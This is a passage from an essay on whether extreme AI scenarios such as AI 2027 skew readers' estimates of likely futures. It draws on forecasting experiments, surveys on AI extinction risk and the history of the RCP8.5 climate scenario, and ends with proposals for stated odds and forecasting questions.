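Goodwin and colleagues ran the experiment that most resembles reading a scenario with two opposite endings. They gave 68 business students the past 20 weeks of sales figures for six phones and tablets and asked them to forecast the next week's sales. Some students saw only these figures. The others also read a best-case and a worst-case scenario for each product. The researchers left out a middle-ground scenario to draw attention to extreme levels of demand.

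| What the students saw | Students | Average error (units) |
|---|---|---|
| Sales figures only | 23 | 16.9 |
| Mildly good and bad scenarios | 23 | 24.3 |
| Strongly good and bad scenarios | 22 | 23.4 |

The researchers had generated the sales as random variation around 125 units a week, so 125 was always the best forecast. The scenarios increased the average error by about 40% without making the students systematically too optimistic or too pessimistic. The students seem to have believed whichever scenario matched the latest week's sales and discounted the other, so that after a good week, the best case looked like the start of a trend. The scenarios also didn't eliminate overconfidence, since nearly all the students in every group underestimated how much sales varied.

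If readers of *AI 2027* behave in the same way, they will find the race ending more convincing after an alarming incident and the slowdown ending more convincing after a success in AI safety, so their opinions will swing with the news. But the comparison is a loose one, because the experiment had business students forecast next week's tablet sales. It also had no group that read a middle-ground scenario alongside the extreme ones, so it can't show whether adding one would have helped.

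Pairing two extreme scenarios may also make each seem more extreme. In two experiments reported in *Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting* (2019), people forecast product demand and a stock index on the assumption that a particular scenario would come true. They made more extreme forecasts, and were more confident in them, if they had also seen the opposite scenario. The opposite scenario should have made no difference, since they were assuming the first one would come true. People were forecasting what would happen under a given scenario, so the results don't show that they thought either scenario was more likely.

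The research as a whole does not support a simple rule. *Supporting Judgment in Predictive Analytics*, a later review and experiment, finds mixed evidence on whether scenarios help forecasters. Scenarios can lead people to underestimate uncertainty, but they can also make people more willing to accept a statistical model's forecast. This second effect helps when the model is good, but there is no such model for the long-run effects of AI.

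### Experiments about AI

The largest change of opinion about AI in these studies followed a public event at Harvard University in March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for about 13 minutes on the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions at the end. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the answers of 89 people who completed a survey both before and after.

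Respondents estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment if companies continued developing it largely unimpeded. The mean estimate rose from 50.5% before the event to 56.9% after it. Of the 89 respondents, 29 raised their estimate, six lowered it and 54 did not change it. The change was larger among people who said they had known little about the subject.

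| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

(One further person had heard nothing about the arguments before.)

The participants were unusual in that they had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and their average risk estimate before it began was already three times the 16.2% that AI researchers gave to a similar question in 2023. The matched sample leaves out about half of the audience of roughly 180. The study had no control group, and Soares both gave the talk and co-wrote the study. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that some people may have felt pressure to report a higher risk after hearing the case for it, though the survey was anonymous.

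The answer format adds some noise because people chose among seven ranges and the analysis used the midpoint of each. Someone who moved from 39% to 41% would count as having moved from 30% to 50%. The survey also waited until after the event to ask whether people already knew the arguments, and those whose opinions had changed may have been more inclined to say the arguments were new to them.

Even so, noise alone would have lowered about as many people's estimates as it raised, so something at the event raised them, at least for that evening. The event was mostly argument and discussion, which makes the result better evidence about hearing an advocate than about reading a story. It also doesn't show how the same audience would have reacted to an equally good speaker who expected a mixed future.

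AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* found that written arguments had a much smaller effect in a casual poll of about 570 Americans. In the main round, 500 people estimated how likely advanced AI was to cause extinction or substantial disempowerment, read one argument and estimated again. The second estimate was higher for 20% of them, lower for 15% and the same for 65%. The average rose by about 1.3 points.

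A small change in the poll's presentation also changed the direction in which estimates moved. In a small first round, each argument came with a list of counterarguments, and 21 people lowered their estimates while only seven raised them. When AI Impacts removed the counterarguments, estimates rose on average. One of the eleven arguments was a decoy, claiming only that AI might contribute a lot to making music. Participants rated it the third most compelling reason to think that AI might threaten humanity. The decoy was among the least effective arguments at raising their estimates, but the ratings give little reason to think that people weighed the arguments carefully.

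*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports the biggest experiments, three studies of news headlines with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Each group saw five headlines with short introductions about AI's threat to humanity's existence, its immediate harms or its benefits, except for a control group that saw none. Headlines about existential threats raised ratings of AI's capability to cause such disasters by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 in the third.

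That change is modest, and it isn't a change in probability, because the question asked how likely AI was to be something that "will cause or be capable of causing" a problem. A person could give a high rating to something AI might be able to do but probably won't. Hoes and Gilardi noticed this and added separate questions about likelihood and impact in the later studies. The effect they found consistently was on capability.

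The main result of the headlines experiments was that participants stayed more concerned about immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses than about existential ones, whichever headlines they saw. In the second study, the existential headlines seemed to lower the perceived impact of immediate harms slightly, but the third study did not replicate this. Most of these harms belong to intermediate futures, so people can apparently become more worried about an extreme outcome without losing interest in milder ones. The experiments did not test whether people also keep the same probability for a mixed outcome.

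Two other experiments suggest that beliefs about AI can stay the same or change in unexpected ways. Anil Menon and a co-author told randomly chosen groups of Americans that AI able to threaten their jobs would arrive either soon or much later. According to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*, those told it would come soon were not significantly more alarmed.

The only one of these AI experiments to use a story of conflict was a pilot with 42 people from a Telegram channel for readers of LessWrong, a forum where many people discuss AI risk. About half of them first read a story that asked them to imagine being the US president as China was about to hand control of its military to a rapidly improving AI and advisers recommended an immediate strike. *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates* reports that this group then gave higher probabilities than the control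 group to four kinds of cooperation between the two countries within a century. Its estimates were 28% for mutual inspections of AI laboratories, compared with 23% in the control group, and 19% for a robust joint pause in AI development, compared with 13%.

Each group had about 20 people, so these differences could easily change in a larger experiment. But they give some reason not to assume that readers simply expect more of whatever they have just read about. A story of near-disaster can also make people think that governments will act to prevent a disaster. If readers of the race ending reacted this way, some of them might raise their probability of an intermediate outcome.

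### A reader who counts scenarios

People could also misjudge what is likely if they treat the scenarios they have read as a fair sample of possible futures, even if those scenarios aren't vivid. A simple model shows how far this mistake would shift their beliefs.

Suppose a reader gives catastrophe a 15% chance, an intermediate outcome 65% and utopia 20%. The reader holds this view as firmly as if they had seen 20 worlds develop advanced AI, with 3 ending in catastrophe, 13 in an intermediate outcome and 4 in utopia. The reader then reads ten scenarios, five ending in catastrophe, one in an intermediate outcome and four in utopia, and counts each as another observed world.

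| | Catastrophe | Intermediate | Utopia | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting view, as observations | 3 | 13 | 4 | 20 |
| Scenarios read | 5 | 1 | 4 | 10 |
| Sum | 8 | 14 | 8 | 30 |
| New probability | 27% | 47% | 27% | 100% |

(The new probabilities add up to 101% because of rounding.)

The reader's estimate for the intermediate outcome has fallen from 65% to 47%, so the reader no longer thinks it more likely than not. This change would be correct if the ten stories were reports from ten randomly chosen worlds, but the reader has learned only which endings ten writers chose, and nothing about the world.

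How far the reader moves depends on how firmly they held their first opinion. If that opinion had a weight of 5 observations instead of 20, the probability they give the intermediate outcome would fall to 28%, while with a weight of 100 it would fall only to 60%. This fits the Harvard audience, where people who knew little about the subject moved most, but many other explanations would fit that result too. Reading more stories also moves the reader further. If the reader with a weight of 20 read 50 scenarios with the same mix of endings, the probability would fall to 26%, even if many of the stories were variations on one another.

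Real readers probably do not change their estimates this much. The model raises the probability of catastrophe by almost 12 points, nearly twice the average change after an hour of argument at Harvard and about nine times the change in AI Impacts' poll. No experiment has tested whether people judge likelihood by counting scenarios, and many readers know that writers choose their endings.

A reader who knows how the writers chose their endings should keep their estimate at 65%, regardless of the count. If the ten writers would have produced the same ten endings whatever was going to happen, those endings are equally likely in a world heading for catastrophe and in a world heading for something in between.

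The endings writers choose may be weak evidence about the future, because some writers depict what they expect and may have good reasons for expecting it. For example, a reader might think that a collection dominated by extremes had a 90% chance of appearing if the future will be extreme, and an 80% chance if it will be intermediate. The reader's probability of an intermediate outcome should then fall only from 65% to about 62%, because the collection would probably have appeared either way.

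A scenario can also contain an argument that readers had not considered. If the argument is sound, it is a good reason for them to change their minds, but they should count it only once, even if nine other stories use the same plot.

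## Does the mismatch lead to worse decisions, and what would correct it?

Treating an extreme scenario as the expected future has probably led to some bad decisions about climate change, though critics have not measured how many or how much harm they did. Similar harm from AI scenarios is plausible but mostly conjecture. The climate case also shows that publishing a wider range of scenarios isn't enough, because users may still pick the most extreme one as their default.

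### How an extreme scenario became "business as usual"

Climate models need future greenhouse gas levels as inputs, so in 2011 researchers published four "representative concentration pathways" (RCPs), each named after the extra energy the climate system would be trapping in 2100, in watts per square metre. The highest, RCP8.5, assumed no climate policy, rapid population growth and about five times as much coal use by the end of the century.

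The creators of the climate scenario RCP8.5 meant it as a high-end case. More than 90% of the other no-policy scenarios in the literature had lower emissions, according to *The high-emissions 'RCP8.5' global warming scenario* (Hausfather, 2019). But the other three pathways all assumed some climate policy, so anyone who wanted to model a world without it had to use RCP8.5. The paper that introduced RCP8.5 called it "a high-emission business as usual scenario", and hundreds of later papers called it simply "business as usual". Keywan Riahi, the original paper's lead author, told Hausfather that the wording should have been clearer.

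Heavy coal use seemed a reasonable assumption in 2011, after coal use had grown by nearly 50% in a decade. Then emissions growth slowed, and solar and wind power became much cheaper. In 2017 two researchers called RCP8.5's return to coal "exceptionally unlikely". Hausfather and Peters (2020), in the *Nature* comment *Emissions*, urged colleagues to stop presenting the worst case as the most likely outcome.

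Many researchers went on using RCP8.5. *How Climate Scenarios Lost Touch With Reality* (Pielke and Ritchie, 2021) counted almost 7,200 papers on Google Scholar that used it between the start of 2020 and mid-June 2021, or about 14 a day. *How Climate Science Lost Its Way on Scenarios* (Pielke, 2026) reports that RCP8.5 accounted for more than half of references to the four pathways in the US government's 2018 climate assessment, and about a third in the IPCC's fifth assessment report. An equal split would have given each pathway a quarter. These counts include work that correctly presents RCP8.5 as a worst case, so they don't measure how often it was misused.

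### What the critics say followed

Pielke and Ritchie report that the scenarios feed into the US government's estimate of the damage each tonne of carbon dioxide does, which officials use to weigh the costs and benefits of regulations. They also point to a $40 billion industry that sells climate projections to companies and governments. Pielke adds that banks base stress tests on these scenarios and that engineers consult them when setting standards for roads and bridges.

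This shows where the scenarios were used, but not which loans, regulations or bridges would have been different without them. Planning for too much warming isn't always a mistake, because a flood barrier that is too high wastes money, but one that is too low may let a city flood.

The most convincing evidence of misuse comes from Gavin Schmidt, who directs NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies and defends high-end climate scenarios. In *Scenarios, schmenarios…* (2026), Schmidt dismisses much of the recent criticism as bad faith but agrees that banks and consultants have used climate projections as if they were predictions. Schmidt adds that people who plan how to adapt to climate change have often assumed that one particular pathway was the most likely.

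The choice of baseline also affects how successful climate policy seems. Hausfather, Peters and Forster (2026), in *On the death of RCP8.5*, estimate that current policies would lead to about 2.8 °C of warming by 2100. That is 1.7 °C less than under RCP8.5, but only 0.7 °C less than the average no-policy scenario. Anyone who assumes the world was on the RCP8.5 path will therefore credit policy and cheaper clean energy with more than twice as much progress as someone who uses the average scenario.

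RCP8.5 also gave opponents of climate policy an easy target. In May 2025 a White House order cited government agencies' use of it as an example of misleading science. In April 2026 researchers published the next generation of scenarios and left out emissions as high as RCP8.5's, which they now considered implausible. President Trump announced that the UN's "top climate committee" had admitted its projections were wrong. McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather (2026) point out in *Factcheck* that the IPCC had neither created RCP8.5 nor made such an admission, and that the scenario was never a prediction. But many people had treated it as one, which made Trump's claim easier to believe.

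### Why researchers still want extreme scenarios

A climate model responds to the gases in the atmosphere, regardless of the economic assumptions behind them. Schmidt therefore argues that modellers need a high scenario even if nobody expects it, because large changes are easier to distinguish from natural variation. In its last assessment, the IPCC described worlds 3 °C or 4 °C warmer by averaging the models that reached those temperatures, and in practice enough models did so only under the successor to RCP8.5.

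Schmidt also mentions models of the Greenland ice sheet, none of which showed it melting as fast as it actually has, even under RCP8.5. If a model reacts too weakly, an exaggerated input may produce a more realistic result. This argument is weaker than the others, since a planner can't know in advance whether two errors will cancel out.

Severe warming could also follow from moderate emissions if the climate is more sensitive than expected. Hausfather and colleagues put the chance of at least 4 °C by 2100 under current policies at about 2%. Showing that one path to a disaster is implausible doesn't rule out the disaster, whether it is severe warming or AI destroying humanity.

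Pielke accepts that extreme scenarios are useful for exploring how the climate works, but would keep that work separate from research meant to inform decisions. The two sides therefore agree on more than their tone suggests. They disagree mainly about how much damage the confusion did and whether it was a failure of scientific integrity.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

People can use an AI scenario for something its authors didn't intend, as they have with RCP8.5. *AI 2027* describes a faster future than most of its authors expected, and a reader who misses this may take it as the normal course of events.

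But climate scenarios are much easier to check than AI scenarios. Researchers have compared actual emissions with the four pathways every year since 2012, and over the past decade emissions have been closest to RCP4.5, one of the two middle pathways. AI scenarios contain some numbers that can be checked, such as the date by which AI can do a certain task. But no annual measurement shows whether the world is moving towards permanent disempowerment, utopia or something in between.

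Even with good data, experts gave RCP8.5 very different probabilities. Hausfather reports that a survey of energy experts put it at 5% among futures without climate policy, while a study co-written by the economist William Nordhaus gave a 35% chance of exceeding it by 2100. *High radiative forcing climate scenario relevance analyzed with a ten-million-member ensemble* puts the chance that emissions in 2100 will exceed those of RCP8.5's successor at far below 1%. Some of the disagreement comes from differences in the questions, but the spread still suggests that nobody should expect precise probabilities for the endings of AI scenarios.

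Climate damage increases with warming, so a city that prepares for 4.5 °C has done most of what it needs for 2.8 °C. But preparing for AI that tries to kill everyone may do little for a country where AI has taken a fifth of the jobs, so neglecting intermediate outcomes could do more harm in AI policy than in climate policy. However, no AI scenario has been used nearly as widely as RCP8.5, which appears in regulation, finance and thousands of papers, so any harm so far is probably much smaller.

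### What neglecting the middle could cost

Preparing for one extreme scenario can make other disasters more likely, as happened in nuclear strategy. *The Rise of the Futurists* (Montgomery and Nelson, 2020) cites the cognitive scientist Nancy Kanwisher's claim that 90% of the nuclear war scenarios written in 1960 at RAND, a US research organisation, assumed a surprise attack on the United States. Such an attack was very unlikely, but preparing for it meant keeping weapons ready to launch immediately, which made an accidental war more likely. Military planners had other reasons to want a fast response, so the scenarios don't fully explain this readiness. By analogy, a government that thinks only about a rival's superintelligence might rush poorly tested AI into its armed forces and cause a serious accident, even if superintelligence never arrives, though this is conjecture.

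Montgomery and Nelson argue that exotic AI scenarios crowd out more likely ones. For example, they think the scenario in which an AI turns the world into paperclips distracts from one in which an AI deliberately seizes power. Both scenarios are extreme, so even a reader who only cares about catastrophe could be reading about the less likely one.

Less extreme scenarios can reveal problems that officials are able to fix. In 2001 American policymakers took part in Dark Winter, an exercise about a smallpox attack. It showed that hospitals had no spare capacity for a surge of patients and that state and federal authorities would clash over who was in charge. A similar exercise could simulate an AI failure that shuts down a country's payment system for a week. LEAP's median expert gave a 62% chance that AI will cause a deadly or very expensive event by 2050, so the premise of such an exercise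 would be plausible.

Private decisions could suffer too. Suppose that saving $100 now is worth $200 to someone in an intermediate future, and nothing if humanity dies out or becomes so rich that money stops mattering. If the intermediate future has a 65% chance, the expected benefit is $130, so saving is worthwhile. At 47%, the benefit is $94, so it isn't. In the earlier example, a reader who mistook ten mostly extreme scenarios for ten observations would move from 65% to 47%. Someone who believed that only the two extremes were possible would save nothing. Similar reasoning applies to spending six years training for a profession. This arithmetic shows that such decisions can depend almost entirely on the probability of an intermediate future, but not that a scenario has led anyone to spend their pension.

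### Documented uses of AI scenarios

British government departments have tested policies against a set of AI scenarios that the Government Office for Science developed in 2023. The office wants the 2026 set to become a "shared baseline" for the whole government and encourages each department to consider what every scenario would mean for its own area. Its report doesn't name a policy that changed because of the scenarios, so it is evidence that officials used them but not that their decisions improved.

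With a shared baseline, the education and employment ministries would at least be planning for the same futures. But it can also spread one mistake across every department, as RCP8.5 did across climate research. The office's five scenarios reduce this risk, but only if departments use all of them.

The choice of which scenarios to include can also affect policy. CFG built its set from nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether anyone has published a very powerful model openly and whether safeguards prevent large-scale misuse. The team reduced the 512 possible combinations of answers to about ten types of scenario. It left out the combination of powerful open models and no large-scale misuse, "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse matters more to policymakers. This is a sensible way to keep a report short, but officials who read nothing else would see the dangers of open models without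 the case in which they do little harm, and might restrict them too readily.

Other evidence of influence is weaker. Vice President Vance said he had read *AI 2027*, which shows that the story reached a powerful person, but not that it changed a decision.

### Would milder scenarios make people complacent?

Some people worry that more moderate scenarios would make serious risks easier to ignore. Climate scientists have already had this argument. Mann (2020), in *The STORY about the ‘business as usual’ story is misleading*, objected to Hausfather and Peters's comment. A month earlier, Hausfather had published a similar piece arguing that business as usual would probably lead to only 3 °C of warming. Mann wrote that a *Wall Street Journal* op-ed then relied heavily on that piece to dismiss the need for rapid cuts in emissions.

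For AI, the worry would be that someone who reads ten believable stories about unemployment and better medicine will come to see extinction as a fringe concern. That would be dangerous if extinction, though less likely, accounts for most of the expected loss. People sometimes treat small probabilities as zero. Montgomery and Nelson recall that before September 2001, US agencies thought it highly unlikely that terrorists would use aircraft as weapons, so they failed to act on warnings that this might happen.

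The objection deserves to be taken seriously, but little direct evidence supports it. One op-ed shows that a writer found the milder baseline useful, but it doesn't show that readers became less concerned. Overstating the likely outcome is also politically damaging, as Trump's response to the end of RCP8.5 shows. A writer who plays down intermediate outcomes to keep people worried may lose their trust when the extreme outcome doesn't arrive on time.

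A moderate scenario can guard against complacency by stating the danger that remains. For the world's current path, Hausfather and colleagues estimate 2.8 °C of warming by 2100, but they also give a 2% chance of 4 °C or more and add that warming would reach about 3.7 °C by 2150 because emissions never fall to zero. An AI scenario that ends in 2035 with society intact could likewise include its authors' estimate of the chance of a later catastrophe.

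### Should scenarios have probabilities?

Pielke and Ritchie describe how, in the late 1990s, the scientists preparing new emissions scenarios for the IPCC argued about whether to say how likely each one was. Stephen Schneider, a climate scientist, argued that policy analysts needed probabilities to judge how serious the projected effects were, and would have to work out their own if none were given. Other scientists replied that nobody could assess the likelihood of a whole century of social and economic change, and that probabilities would give users the false impression that the future was predictable.

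Schneider's opponents won, and the IPCC published the scenarios in 2000 without probabilities. It emphasised four of them so that users would not take a middle one as the best guess. Some environmental groups disliked the result for a different reason, fearing that scenarios in which emissions fell a little without climate policy would weaken the case for having one.

The history of RCP8.5 supports Schneider's prediction. Its creators gave it no likelihood, and many users in effect supplied one by calling it business as usual. But later estimates of its likelihood ranged from less than 1% to 35%, which also supports the other side, because a single official figure would have hidden a lot of disagreement. A range, with the reasons for it, would have been better than a precise number or no number.

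Probabilities for AI scenarios should refer to classes of outcomes rather than detailed stories. The Government Office for Science leaves likelihoods out of the scope of its 2026 report, arguing that calculating probabilities can't resolve deep uncertainty. But the report does say that by 2030 AI systems will "likely" operate more autonomously and do a broader range of professional tasks. The office could go a little further and estimate the chance of each of its three levels of AI ability, without rating the five scenarios themselves. Officials would then know whether Take-Off, the only scenario with the highest level of ability, is a remote possibility or something to prepare for now.

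### Would more varied sets help?

The four RCPs included two middle pathways, but researchers still favoured RCP8.5. A balanced set of scenarios therefore lets users consider intermediate outcomes but doesn't ensure that they will. Montgomery and Nelson note that decision-makers who receive several scenarios often fix on one and judge everything else against it.

Clearer scenario names may help, because a scenario called "high" is harder to mistake for the expected path than one called RCP8.5. According to Carbon Brief's *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, the new climate scenarios have plain labels that run from "low-to-negative" to "high". They also replace the old no-policy worlds with ones in which current policies continue, get stronger or get weaker.

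Software could make sets of scenarios more varied from the start. *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) introduces a program that takes a description of the world and a list of possible events, finds every distinct outcome that a limited number of events can produce, and writes one scenario for each. The program doesn't rank outcomes by likelihood, so familiar futures get no advantage.

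The researchers tried the program on six countries, using data on their relations at the start of 2021 and allowing up to five events. Six countries form 15 pairs, so there are 32,768 possible combinations of war and peace. The program found that eight of these could be reached, involving wars between five of the pairs. The three pairs that did go to war by January 2026 were all among those five. Five pairs picked at random would have had about a 2% chance of including all three. But the team wrote the program's rules after those wars had begun, so hindsight may have influenced which events the rules allowed. In a second test, on shipping, the program anticipated the 2021 blockage of the Suez Canal and the diversion of container ships from the Red Sea, but missed the factory stoppages of January 2024.

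The researchers have not applied the method to the future of AI. To do so, someone would first have to decide which events are possible and which differences between outcomes matter. If the list of outcomes included three kinds of takeover but only one kind of muddling through, most of the resulting scenarios would still be extreme. The limit on events could also favour intermediate endings, much as a 2030 deadline does.

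### Stated odds and forecasting questions

Authors can also say how likely they think their own scenario is. This takes little effort, but the experience with RCP8.5 suggests that the statement has to be prominent. Its developers warned in a technical paper that RCP8.5 could not serve as the no-policy reference for the other pathways, which rested on different assumptions about population, technology and the economy. Users ignored the warning for years. The *AI 2027* team published its median dates for general AI, and newspapers still confused these with the year in which the story was set. Authors who want readers to remember the odds should put them on the first page, next to the ending they refer to.

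Forecasting questions would let other people test those odds. CFG has done some of the groundwork by defining the conditions in its scenarios precisely enough to check. Two of these conditions are that AI agents make AI research at least three times as fast, and that AI raises US unemployment by at least five percentage points. A forecasting platform could ask how likely each is by 2030, and how likely the second is if the first happens. The answers would also show whether forecasters agree with CFG about which combinations were too implausible to include.

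Such questions work best for intermediate outcomes such as unemployment or cybercrime, because forecasters can score those predictions within a few years, unlike predictions about extinction. This kind of tracking is useful, but it may not lead to a quick correction. The yearly comparison of emissions with the climate pathways made the gap between RCP8.5 and reality visible, yet researchers did not replace the high-end scenarios until 2026.

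Schmidt and Pielke, who agree on little else about RCP8.5, both want scenario makers to update their work far more often, ideally every year. The British government took three years to replace its first set of AI scenarios, and it had published that first set nearly two years after developing it. AI changed so much in the meantime that the government had to rewrite its evidence entirely. A short annual revision that dropped outdated scenarios and adjusted the odds of the rest would probably help officials more than a longer report every three years.
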